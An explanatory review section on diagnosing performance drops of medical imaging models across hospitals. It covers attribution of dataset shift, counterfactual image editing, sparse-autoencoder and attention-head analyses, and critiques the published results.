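The images and labels were the same for both models, and each model's performance dropped by about seven points. The standard model's drop came entirely from a change in the mix, while DANN's came mostly from a changed relation. Cai and colleagues used this to explain why DANN had not helped, and it works well for that purpose. But a hospital that wants to know whether its scans or its labels caused the drop could get opposite answers from two sets of features. For example, if the features don't capture blur, B's blurred scans look like A's sharp ones, and the errors that blur causes count as a changed relation.

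Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their tests. They generated artificial photographs of faces, shifted attributes such as baldness or glasses, and usually identified which ones they had shifted, with an average accuracy between 72% and 100% depending on the number shifted. But they left out of their list of possible causes the step from attributes to image, which is the step a hospital's new scanner would affect, partly because it was "high-dimensional and difficult to work with".

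### Labels and sample size

All of these methods need labels from hospital B. Cai and colleagues designed their method for teams with enough labels to test a model but too few to train one, which is the case at many hospitals. For segmentation, though, an expert has to draw a full outline for each label.

Labels also limit how the result can be interpreted. As with any finding of concept shift, attributing a large share of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and labels doesn't explain why that relation changed. Feng and colleagues list several possible causes and leave it to the team to investigate. Wu and colleagues similarly acknowledge that part of their unexplained remainder could come from differences in how each hospital produced its labels. They cite an informal estimate that up to 15% of the labels in the Boston data may have been affected.

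The number of cases needed may be the most serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues measured the error of their estimates in a simulation with one input and one outcome, where they could calculate the true shares exactly. The true share of the changed relation between input and outcome was 0.17. With the type of classifier they used in their main experiments, the typical error was also about 0.17 with 5,000 samples, falling to about 0.12 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 50,000. They acknowledge the variance and suggest that better ways of estimating the weights might reduce it. Gordaliza and colleagues had 53 patients, and a brain scan has millions of voxels, compared with the simulation's single input.

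The number of mixtures also grows quickly with the number of mechanisms. Two mechanisms need four scores, five need 32, and the 16 diagnoses in the readmission study would need 65,536. Feng and colleagues handle this by sampling some of the mixtures and widening the confidence intervals to account for the sampling.

With only two or three suspected causes, hospital B may do better to measure the mixtures than to estimate them. The earlier relabelling test, in which both hospitals' experts outline the same scans, gives all four scores that the Shapley formula needs, without any classifier or weights. In that example, annotation accounts for (0.14 + 0.15)/2 = 0.145 of the drop and the scans account for (0.03 + 0.04)/2 = 0.035. The 0.035 still combines the effects of the scanner and the patients. To separate them, the team would need some patients scanned at both hospitals.

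## Testing a suspected cause by altering the images

Few hospitals can scan the same patients on both machines, but a team can imitate that comparison by altering images it already has. If hospital B's scanner is the suspected cause, the team takes labelled scans from hospital A, changes only what the scanner would have changed, and runs the model on both versions. The patients, their lesions and the experts' outlines stay the same, so they can't explain any difference in the model's score.

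Altering images gives stronger evidence than comparing two real groups of patients, because the groups usually differ in other ways too, and reweighting can adjust only for recorded differences. It also requires far fewer patients. Suppose Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across patients, but the change in score between the two versions of a patient's scan has a standard deviation of only 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.03, a team needs about 390 patients in each of two separate groups, or about two dozen patients whose scans it alters.

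### Blur, noise and brightness

The simplest alterations need only ordinary image-processing software. The team adds blur or noise, or changes the brightness, in steps and notes when the score falls. Where possible, it should base the strength of the alteration on measurements of B's scans. In the MS example, B's scanner takes thicker image slices, and averaging neighbouring slices of A's scans imitates that fairly closely. If mean Dice on A's scans falls from 0.80 to 0.73, slice thickness alone can lower the model's score by about 0.07 on A's patients.

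The team can also use this approach to follow up a slice discovery result. In the earlier example, the model failed on 25% of blurred scans and 10% of sharp ones, but sicker patients may move more, so their illness could explain the difference. The team can blur the sharp scans and run the model again. If the failure rate rises to about 25%, blur is enough to cause the problem. If it stays near 10%, illness becomes the more likely explanation, although the model could also be failing because of the faint repeated edges that movement leaves on an MRI scan, which a simple blur filter doesn't reproduce.

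Software can help a team explore many such changes. *SEG-RobustEye* (Popa, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool for models that outline structures in endoscopy images. A developer applies realistic transformations and looks at their effect on the whole dataset, on subgroups and on single images. Developers tried the tool on real cases as a proof of concept. This trial does not yet show that it finds causes other methods miss.

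### Editing one region

A suspected shortcut is often confined to one part of the image, such as a text marker in the corner of an X-ray. The team can paint over the marker and see whether the prediction changes. The patch itself could change the prediction, so the team should also paint a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control.

A chest drain or a diseased area of lung is harder to remove convincingly. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did this with a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. The user marks one region to change and another to keep, and describes the desired result in words. The model redraws the region to change, restores the region to keep, and may adjust the surroundings to fit.

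Pérez-García and colleagues edited X-rays to remove the disease and leave the shortcut in place. For COVID-19, they followed DeGrave and colleagues in taking positive and negative images from different collections. They then made 2,774 X-rays that kept the original markers but showed no signs of the disease. For pneumothorax, the real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, and they created 628 by editing.

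| Model | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, trained to detect it | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, trained to detect and outline it | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first COVID-19 model still classified nearly every edited image as positive. The second model for each disease served as a control, because its accuracy should also have collapsed if the editing had left artefacts that disrupt any classifier. The COVID-19 control's accuracy held steady, but the pneumothorax control's fell by 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute that drop to some remaining reliance on drains, though artefacts could have contributed.

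### Generating the same patient on another scanner

A scanner affects the whole image, so there is no single region to edit. A counterfactual image shows how the same patient's image would have looked if one thing, such as the scanner, had been different. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such images can be used to predict how a model's performance will change.

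Their generator is a hierarchical variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into codes at several levels of detail and rebuilds the image from them. It models the scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex as each affecting the image. To simulate a different scanner, the generator computes an image's codes using the label of the scanner that produced it, then rebuilds the image from the same codes with a different scanner label. Because the label supplies the scanner's effect on the image, the codes should mostly hold the patient's anatomy.

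The team trained the classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest and to sort mammograms from EMBED into four categories of breast density. They used three architectures: ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which combine small local patterns into larger ones, and ViT-B/16, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. They trained each one three times from different random starts.

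The chest X-ray classifiers were trained on images from one scanner manufacturer, or from one sex, and tested on real images from the other. The mammogram classifiers were trained on images from one scanner and tested on real images from three others. Stammel and colleagues matched the real test groups on pneumonia and age, or on breast density, so that prevalence would not distort the comparison. They then measured the difference between the change in performance predicted by each artificial test and the real change. For comparison, they also applied five simple alterations: gamma correction (which changes brightness unevenly), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

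The table gives the average error in points out of 100. The metric is AUC for mammograms and average precision for chest X-rays. Average precision summarises PPV across different levels of sensitivity.

| New test group | Generated images | Five simple alterations |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips scanner | 1.7 | 4.1–4.5 |
| X-rays, IDC scanner | 3.2 | 3.1–8.6 |
| X-rays, male patients | 1.3 | 1.8–2.7 |
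| X-rays, female patients | 1.1 | 1.7–3.7 |
| X-rays, other scanner and sex (four combinations) | 0.3–3.2 | 1.1–12.2 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3–1.9 |

Generated images gave the closest estimates in every test, including all four combinations, except on the IDC and Lorad scanners. They also predicted the direction of the change correctly in every scanner test on chest X-rays, 83% of the tests on sex and 96% of those on mammograms. Performance improved on IDC images, which the generated images predicted but the simple alterations did not.

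The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93 for the X-ray scanners, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration. For sex, it was 0.85 compared with about 0.47, and for scanner and sex together, it was 0.95 compared with 0.44. For mammograms, it was 0.69, and the simple alterations did worse.

The high correlation for scanners should be interpreted cautiously because it pools nine classifiers that moved to Philips with nine that moved to IDC. Kendall's τ, which measures how often two lists rank pairs in the same order, was 0.49. A test that separated the two moves perfectly but ranked the nine classifiers within each at random would average a τ of 81/153, or 0.53. So the generated images showed which move was harmful, but there is little evidence that they could be used to predict which classifier would cope best. For sex, τ was 0.70, which suggests some ability to rank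 classifiers.

The 2000D result is weaker than its place in the table suggests. The simple alterations hardly changed performance on mammograms, so their errors of 3.3 to 4.0 points are roughly the size of the real drop. The generated images had an error of 3.1 points, so they missed most of the drop.

None of these tests involved an outside hospital. The real comparisons were between scanners or sexes within the same collection. The generator had been trained on images from the target scanner, so Hospital B would need images from its own scanner, though not labels for them. The simple alterations were at a disadvantage because the team applied each at one fixed strength and the classifiers had already been trained on similar changes. Stammel and colleagues present them as common robustness tests, not as the best available predictors.

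### Swapping the context inside a tumour model

Stammel and colleagues leave three-dimensional scans to future work. In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, Le, Tran and Le (2026) alter features inside the network instead of generating a scan. The first version, posted in July 2026, introduced TRACE-Seg3D, a model that outlines gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The model separates features meant to describe the disease from those meant to describe the imaging context. The test keeps the disease features, replaces the context features with those from other scans and measures how much the outline changes.

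The example images show unstable outlines near tumour boundaries and in small spots, but Le and colleagues do not report how many of these were failures that Dice or HD95 had missed. Their clearest result on small structures concerns false islands of enhancing tumour, the part that brightens after an injection of contrast agent. When a model trained on the public BraTS collection was run on scans from the University of Texas Southwestern (UTSW), a clean-up step removed 53% of the false positives and raised precision from 67% to 84%. But that step deletes islands smaller than 32 voxels without using the context test, and anyone with expert outlines could also find the false islands by computing precision. The study therefore doesn't show that any failure could be found only with the context test.

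A revised version applies the test to an ordinary trained network. Within each feature channel F, it replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ with those of a training scan, μ′ and σ′:

F̃ = σ′ · (F − μ)/σ + μ′

The network then draws a new outline. The test repeats this with four training scans and averages the Dice score between the new outlines and the original, so no expert has to outline anything. The instability score is 1 minus that average, so an average of 0.85 gives a score of 0.15.

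Le and colleagues defined failures as the fifth of patients with the lowest true Dice and tested how well the instability score identified them. Across four combinations of training and test data, the score's mean AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.836 for the network's own uncertainty and 0.872 for disagreement among three separately trained networks. Combining instability with uncertainty gave a mean AUC of 0.891. In the largest test, on 357 UTSW patients, instability alone did no better than disagreement among the three networks (0.893 against 0.899).

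This version defines a failure as low Dice, so the results can't reveal failures that Dice doesn't capture. They suggest that the score can help a hospital choose which unlabelled scans an expert should check. Explaining the failures is harder because the "context" contains more than imaging information. A simple classifier could use it to identify the site of a BraTS scan with an accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.17 for guessing, but could also identify the tumour's grade with an accuracy of 0.77. Swapping the context may therefore swap some information about the disease.

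### Edits that change too much

Generated images have the same problem. If an image changes in more ways than the team intended, or contains artefacts, a different prediction doesn't show that the scanner is the cause.

Pérez-García and colleagues added fluid to images of healthy lungs with an existing editing method that used no masks. A robust lung segmentation model scored a Dice of 0.80 on the edited images, compared with 0.94 when masks protected the anatomy. The unmasked edits had moved the lung borders, so the original outlines were no longer correct. A team that trusted those images would have wrongly blamed the model for the lower score. They say that even with masks, nobody can fully rule out unwanted changes.

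Unwanted changes can also be hard to see. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the apparent direction from which an X-ray was taken. After the edit, a classifier could still identify the patient's sex in 93% to 95% of images from three generators, but in only 73% from a hierarchical variational autoencoder, the type that Stammel and colleagues used. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that changing the disease finding with a diffusion model also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex.

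These side effects arise because a generator learns from real images, in which attributes occur together. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, note that generating counterfactual images becomes harder as these associations grow stronger. In the PadChest experiment, pneumonia was about three times as common in one scanner's test images as in the other's (6.1% against 2.0%). The generator had no pneumonia labels, so it may have learned some signs of pneumonia as part of a scanner's appearance. The generator's training data can therefore reintroduce the confounding that a team hoped to avoid by altering images instead of comparing two patient groups.

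*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes the first three checks in this table, which many later studies use:

| Check | What the team does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Rebuilds the image without changing anything and compares it with the original | The generator may ignore every requested change |
| Reversibility | Changes the scanner, changes it back and compares | The same |
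| Effectiveness | Uses classifiers to confirm that the scanner changed and other attributes did not | The edit may alter something no classifier looks for |
| Control model | Runs a model known not to rely on the suspected feature | Different models may react to different artefacts |
| Real paired scans | Compares the edit with the same person's scan on the other machine | Few people have such scans |

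*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator gets a perfect score on the first two measures if it always returns the original image. A team therefore also needs to measure effectiveness. If the team changes two attributes, *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing the result of changing them one after the other with the result of changing both at once.

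For MS, the team should also check that the altered images preserve each lesion. A new lesion of 0.1 mL takes up less than 0.01% of the brain, so a generator could erase it while barely changing a similarity score for the whole image. The test would then wrongly count the model as missing a lesion that the altered image no longer contained.

Real scans of the same person on different scanners are the strongest check. *CATNUS* (2025) tested a model that outlines parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, on 80 scans of one healthy man from 20 scanners. With no expert outlines to compare against, it measured stability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the measured volumes divided by their mean. *Improved inter-scanner MS lesion segmentation by adversarial training on longitudinal data* (2020) shows scans of one multiple sclerosis (MS) patient from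 Philips, Siemens and GE scanners, and tests reproducibility on repeat scans from several machines.

Hospital B could ask ten of A's patients to have a second scan at B within a few days, before their lesions change much. If Dice falls by 0.08 on the real second scans and by 0.07 on generated ones, the team has some reason to trust the generator for other patients. A repeat scan on A's machine would show how much the outlines vary when the scanner stays the same. Stammel and colleagues compared their generated images with real images of other patients, so their results don't show that any individual image was right.

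### When the prediction stays the same

Suppose the team edits A's scans to look as if they came from B's scanner, and the model's outlines barely change. If the edit passes the checks above, this is good evidence that the simulated change doesn't harm the model's performance on those patients. The scanner could still be contributing to the failure. The edit may have left out the feature that matters, or B's scanner may cause errors only when lesions are small, and most of A's patients have large ones. The team should repeat the test on the patients from A who most resemble B's.

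The mean can also stay steady while results for individual patients change, so the team should check each patient. An outline that stays the same may be wrong in both versions of the image. A model that never finds lesions near the cortex will miss them whichever scanner the image appears to come from, and a classifier that relies on chest drains will give steady answers as long as the drain stays in the image.

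Developers can train a model to be stable without making it more accurate. In their revised paper, Le and colleagues trained networks to keep the same outline when the context changed. The outlines did not consistently improve, and the instability score became worse at identifying patients for whom the model failed.

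## Looking for the cause inside the model

Altering an image can show that a model responds to a scanner or a text marker, but not which part of the network produces the response. A team might look inside the network because the model may contain a shortcut that hasn't yet caused errors on the test images. Also, if one component causes a failure, adjusting it could take less work than retraining the whole model.

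Mechanistic analysis explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal components and tests the explanation by changing them. The team needs access to the model's weights and activations, the numbers each layer computes for an input. A hospital that has bought a commercial product usually has access to neither.

### What a mechanistic diagnosis has to show

To make a mechanistic diagnosis, a team names a component, predicts what changing it will do, changes it and checks the prediction. Suppose hospital B's team believes one component of the MS model responds to the blur from thick image slices and makes the model miss small lesions. If so, turning the component down should bring back missed lesions on B's scans, add few false ones and hardly change the results on A's sharper scans.

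The team also needs to compare the result with the effect of turning down other, equally active components. Say the model misses 120 lesions at B, and turning the component down recovers 50. If turning down any of the others recovers only about five, the comparison supports the explanation. If turning down the others also recovers about 50, the model probably marks too little in general, and many different changes would make it mark more.

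*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It lists three ways current claims fall short. Changing a component often affects several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs and not on others, and several components can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. The paper also cites a language-model feature that governed refusals, which researchers had found using chat conversations and which stopped working on ordinary web text. A component that explains failures at one hospital could likewise fail to explain them at the next.

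### Why a heat map is not enough

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. In *XAI-Driven Diagnosis of Generalization Failure in State-Space Cerebrovascular Segmentation Models*, Abuzeid, El-Bana and Al-Kabbany (2025) used heat maps to explain why their model, which outlines the brain's blood vessels on CT scans, performed much worse on scans from another collection, TopCoW. Its Dice score was 0.860 on the source data and 0.290 on TopCoW.

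Abuzeid and colleagues measured how well the heat maps overlapped with the experts' outlines and with the model's own, dividing the shared area by the total area the two covered. From source to target data, overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 0.47 to 0.10, and overlap with the model's outlines fell from 0.52 to 0.28. They took this as proof that the model relied on spurious features of the source data, such as background noise.

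A simpler explanation for the pattern is that each heat map was computed from the model's own predicted outline, so it highlighted whatever drove the predicted vessels and would tend to lie near them. On TopCoW, the predicted vessels were mostly in the wrong place. A Dice score of D corresponds to D/(2 − D) on this measure of overlap, so the model's outlines overlapped the experts' by only about 0.17. A heat map that matched the predictions perfectly would also have scored only about 0.17, whatever had caused the wrong predictions.

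The result also depends on the type of heat map. On the same source scans, three types overlapped the true vessels by 0.01, 0.19 and 0.47, and Abuzeid and colleagues chose the one that matched best.

The measured differences between the two collections are more useful for a diagnosis. Compared with the source images, TopCoW's slices were 36% thinner and had 3.4 times as much background noise. TopCoW's experts had outlined only the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain, while the source labels ranged from small branches to an aneurysm 26.7 mm wide. If the model correctly outlined arteries outside the circle, they would count as errors against TopCoW's labels, which would be annotation shift.

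Abuzeid and colleagues did not change any of these factors to see whether the score recovered. They could have merged the thin slices, added noise to source scans, or scored the model only within the circle of Willis. They found similar brightness in the two collections, but they compared it within the range for soft tissue. Arteries filled with contrast agent are normally much brighter.

### How Med-SegLens compares models

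Ahmed, Mohammed and Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, changed components inside the network. They trained one architecture, SegFormer-B4, separately on four collections of brain MRI: healthy adults, adults with glioma, children with glioma, and patients with glioma in sub-Saharan Africa. The three tumour models outline the tumour's dead core, its enhancing part, and edema, the swelling around it. The researchers attribute differences between the trained models to the data because the architecture was the same.

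A single number in a network's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because each number helps to represent several things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these activations as a few active features, or latents, out of many. For each segmentation model, Ahmed and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a middle layer:

Z = BatchTopK(X·W_enc + b_enc)

X̂ = Z·W_dec + b_dec

X is a batch of activations, Z contains the latents and X̂ is the reconstruction of X from them. Training makes X̂ as close to X as possible. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents in the batch, an average of 32 per sample, and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder has 16 latents for each number in the layer's output. If the layer described each part of an image with 300 numbers, the autoencoder would have 4,800 latents, with fewer than 1% active at a time.

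The method names a latent by finding the images that activate it most and measuring where in them it is active. This step requires images with expert outlines. A latent that is active mainly on tissue outlined as edema counts as an edema latent. Other measures record how close the activity is to the edge of the brain and how widely it spreads.

Comparing two models is harder because latent 7 in one autoencoder doesn't correspond to latent 7 in another. Each latent has an encoder vector, the pattern that activates it, and a decoder vector, what it adds to the rebuilt activations. Ahmed and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

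For example, suppose latents a and b in one autoencoder have these similarities to latents c and d in another:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing the most similar latents first would match a with c and leave b with d, for a total similarity of 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm matches a with d and b with c, for a total of 1.65.

Ahmed and colleagues match the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately. A latent counts as shared if both matchings pair it with the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.8. The rest are classed as population-specific. The adult glioma model shared 58.9% of its latents with the paediatric model, 43.2% with the sub-Saharan model and 36.1% with the healthy-brain model.

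The researchers tested the shared latents by replacing their values in the adult model with those from the paediatric one. The activity stayed in the same parts of the image, whereas swapping unshared latents disrupted it. They regard this as causal evidence that the shared latents have the same function in both models. But two latents with nearly the same encoder vector will respond almost identically to the same input, so the matching rule largely guarantees this result.

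### What steering changed

Steering is a more demanding test because it changes the model's outlines. Ahmed and colleagues either multiply chosen latents by a number α or add α to them while the model runs, without changing its weights.

They began with the 60 worst cases in each tumour collection and multiplied the most active latents by values from 0.25 to 5. Dice scores here are out of 100.

| Collection | Scans | Share of failures recovered | Mean Dice on failures, before and after |
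|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,251 | 70.6% | 25.3 → 43.0 |
| Paediatric | 99 | 60.0% | 58.8 → 62.0 |
| Sub-Saharan | 60 | 63.3% | 59.2 → 63.8 |

The abstract's claim that this recovered performance in 70% of failure cases uses the figure for the adult collection. In the other two collections, the mean rose by less than five points. The text doesn't define how much a case had to improve to count as recovered. The 70.6% can't be a share of 60 cases, since 42 would be 70.0% and 43 would be 71.7%. The "cases" are probably single image slices, because a later experiment uses 2,844 adult cases and there are only 1,251 adult scans.

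In the experiment more relevant to a new hospital, Ahmed and colleagues ran the adult model on children and the paediatric model on adults. This time they steered latents that control edema, the tissue on which both models did worst, and compared steering with component filtering, which removes stray, disconnected regions from the finished outline.

| | Edema Dice | Reported mean Dice | Mean over the three tumour classes |
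|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult model on children** | | | |
| Unchanged | 39.4 | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| Component filtering | 60.0 | 69.3 | 59.2 |
| Steering by addition | 74.2 | 76.9 | 69.3 |
| Steering by multiplication | 52.3 | 70.6 | 61.0 |
| **Paediatric model on adults** | | | |
| Unchanged | 45.2 | 70.6 | 61.0 |
| Component filtering | 22.0 | 54.7 | 40.1 |
| Steering by addition | 49.3 | 69.2 | 59.2 |
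| Steering by multiplication | 48.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |

The last column is calculated from the published scores for each class. The unchanged adult model scored 59.6, 39.4 and 72.5 on the three tumour classes, which averages 57.2, not the reported 67.8. A mean of 67.8 requires a fourth class with a score of 4 × 67.8 − 171.5 = 99.7, which must be the background. Including the background raises every mean and makes the improvement from steering look smaller, at 9 points instead of 12.

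If the means for the worst cases also include the background, the background alone would contribute about 25, so the adult figure of 25.3 implies that the model scored almost nothing on the tumour.

Steering clearly beat the alternatives when the adult model was applied to children. It gained 34.8 points on edema, while component filtering gained 20.6 without access to the model's internals but lowered the score for the dead core from 59.6 to 48.6. When the pediatric model was applied to adults, steering by addition lowered the mean score, and steering by multiplication raised it by less than a point.

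Part of the rise in edema Dice may come from images without any edema. After component filtering, only 26.2% of the tissue that the adult model marked as edema was correct. On a single image with that precision, Dice could not exceed about 42, but the reported Dice is 60.0, so precision and Dice must be calculated differently for some images. One likely reason is that the Dice of an image with no edema goes from 0 to 100 once filtering removes the last false pixel.

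### Whether the latents explain the failure

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that population-specific latents are causal bottlenecks, meaning that they cause the drop in performance on new populations. The steering results show that edema latents causally affect how much edema the model marks, but they don't establish why the adult model fails on children.

The adult model marked far too much edema in children, with a precision of 22.2%, and turning the edema latents down raised precision to 73.7%. A segmentation model gives every pixel a score for each class and picks the highest, so subtracting a constant from the edema score would also reduce the amount of edema marked, with only one number to set. The paper doesn't report this adjustment. If it worked equally well, the latent experiment would show only that the model marks too much edema, which was already clear from the low precision.

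A model might mark too much edema because edema is less common in children's tumours, because experts outline it by a narrower rule, or because the scanners differ. Steering the model to mark less edema would help in each case, so we can't infer the cause from its success.

Ahmed and colleagues also did not select the helpful latents for being population-specific. For the experiment on children, they chose latents that respond to edema, which they could have done without comparing any models. For the 60 worst cases, they chose the most active latents, and the ones that corrected the outlines mostly represented background.

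The population-specific latents were tested directly by steering the adult model with adult-specific, universally shared and randomly chosen latents. Only the adult-specific latents had a strong effect, mainly on adult scans. Their effect on scans of children and sub-Saharan patients was weak. If these latents caused the failures on other populations, changing them should have a clear effect there too. The random latents are a weak control because most latents are inactive on any given scan, and multiplying an inactive latent does nothing. A fair control would use latents that are as active as the adult-specific ones.

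Choosing α is also a problem. Ahmed and colleagues tried values from −100 to 100 and measured the results against expert outlines of the same cases. A hospital with no labels couldn't do this. Picking the best of many settings on the cases used for scoring also makes the result look better than it would on new patients. A team with some labelled scans could choose α on half of the children and report the score on the other half, but it could use the same scans to tune a threshold instead.

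Ahmed and colleagues reply that they varied α only to analyse its effects, and that results held up across a range of values. They suggest that a hospital could choose α without labels by looking at the model's uncertainty, the stability of its outlines when the image changes slightly, or the predicted lesion volume. These ideas are reasonable, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test any of them. Predicted volume would be hard to use, because a hospital that doesn't know how much edema its patients have can't tell which volume is right.

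Steering recovered 1,344 (47%) of the 2,844 adult cases in which edema Dice was below 50. Turning edema latents down mostly helped where the model had marked too much, turning them up helped where it had marked too little, and setting them to zero worked best where it had done both. Someone therefore has to know which kind of error a case contains before choosing the correction. The paper's table for this experiment gives a starting edema Dice of 65.8, which can't be the average of cases that all score below 50, so that figure probably covers all adult cases.

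Ahmed and colleagues also defend their use of a single layer. They note that early layers respond diffusely and late ones almost entirely to tumour, and argue that because steering had consistent effects, the results are unlikely to be an artefact of the layer they chose. They repeated the experiment with U-Net, an older and widely used segmentation network. In U-Net, turning latents up improved performance in both directions, whereas SegFormer needed edema latents turned down for children. This supports the claim that steering works in more than one architecture, but it also means that a correction developed for one model may not suit another.

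### Whether another autoencoder would find the same latents

Calling a latent population-specific assumes that two autoencoders trained on the same population would find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this assumption on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initialization. To compare the latents, they used the same double matching that Med-SegLens later adopted, but with a looser threshold of 0.7.

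Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their latents, and two trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them, and some of those had clear meanings. They recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to break down activations, not as a full list of the features a model uses.

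If the brain MRI models behaved the same way, more than half of the latents would look population-specific even when the populations were identical. The percentages don't carry over directly, because overlap depends on the model, the number of latents and the training time. Ahmed and colleagues need a baseline from their own setting, but they don't report one. They could get it by training the segmentation model and its autoencoder twice on the adult scans with different random starts. An overlap of 58.9% with the paediatric model would point to a real difference if those two versions shared 95% of their latents, but it would mean almost nothing if they shared 60%.

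Shared initial weights could also raise the overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned that the developers of one collection of autoencoders had started them all from the same random weights, and they suspect that this explains why other researchers found such good matches in that collection. If all four Med-SegLens autoencoders also started from the same weights, some latents may match because training hardly changed them.

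The amount of training data also affects how reproducible the latents are, and the four MRI collections range from 60 scans to 1,251. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of text and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With Gemma-2-2B and the BatchTopK design, 2% of latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. The quality of the rebuilt activations came close to the reference with much less data, so an autoencoder can seem fully trained while its latents are still far from reproducible.

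A small collection could therefore share few latents with the others because its autoencoder had too little data. The sub-Saharan collection is the smallest and has low overlap with all the others, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to scanners and image quality. But size can't explain the whole pattern, because the adult model shares more latents with the paediatric model, trained on 99 scans, than with the healthy-brain model, trained on 576. Whether the scans show tumours seems to matter too.

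Latents differ between runs, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, later work found that the unstable ones contribute little to rebuilding the activations and that different autoencoders cover similar spaces overall. Two autoencoders may therefore describe the same information along different axes. Steering could still work in that case, because a latent can change the outline without being the only correct way to describe the network. But the count of population-specific latents would still be unreliable, because the two autoencoders' latents would not match.

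Ahmed and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say latents are sensitive to the training data and other datasets might produce different ones. They also plan to try letting one latent match several.

Even within one autoencoder, a latent may switch off when it shouldn't. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded sentences without changing their meaning and checked whether the same latents stayed active. For rare latents, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the chance of staying active fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as the number of latents allowed per input rose from 32 to 128. Common latents were much more stable. A rare latent is often barely strong enough to be included, so a small change in the input can let another latent replace it. In medical images, a slight change in noise might switch off a latent for a rare kind of lesion in the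 same way. Nobody has reported this test for Med-SegLens, which uses a different cut-off rule. A team could run it by adding mild noise to each scan and checking which latents switch off.

### An attention head drawn to corner text

Researchers can find some components without an autoencoder. In a vision transformer, each attention head gives every patch of the image a weight that sets how much the patch contributes to the next step of the computation. Researchers can read these weights directly.

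In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the mechanism behind the kind of shortcut that Zech and DeGrave had found from the outside. They examined all 144 heads of ViT-Base/16, a network trained on everyday photographs, while it processed chest X-rays. On the first X-ray they looked at, one head, L8H10, put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch containing text in the top left corner. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%.

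They then ran 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and counted an image as affected if the head gave corner patches more than twice as much attention as central ones. This was true of 123 images (62%). Judging by the reported average per patch, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention, so the 34.6% isn't typical of these images. Of 200 NIH X-rays, 79% were affected, and two related networks had similar heads.

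To test whether text caused this behaviour, Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed it from the images in two ways. Covering the corner with flat grey made the head attend to it even more, probably because the grey patch stood out. Filling the corner with a realistic continuation of the surrounding image reduced attention to it in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in affected images and stayed the same in the others. The head therefore responds to the corner's content. The grey-patch result suggests that the head responds to contrast rather than to text specifically, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi describe it as a detector of contrast in the corner.

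They also asked whether fine-tuning on X-rays would remove the behaviour, which matters to any hospital that plans to retrain.

| Training | Affected images | Originally affected images still affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | |
| Last two layers, 5 rounds | 61.0% | 99.2% |
| All layers, 15 rounds | 62.5% | 98.4% |

Updating the last two layers couldn't have changed the head, which is in the eighth of 12 layers and receives its input from earlier ones. Updating all the layers could have, but the head still attended far more to the corner than to the centre, although the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. Muhumuza and Kalenzi say that fine-tuning may even entrench this pattern, but the increase amounts to two images.

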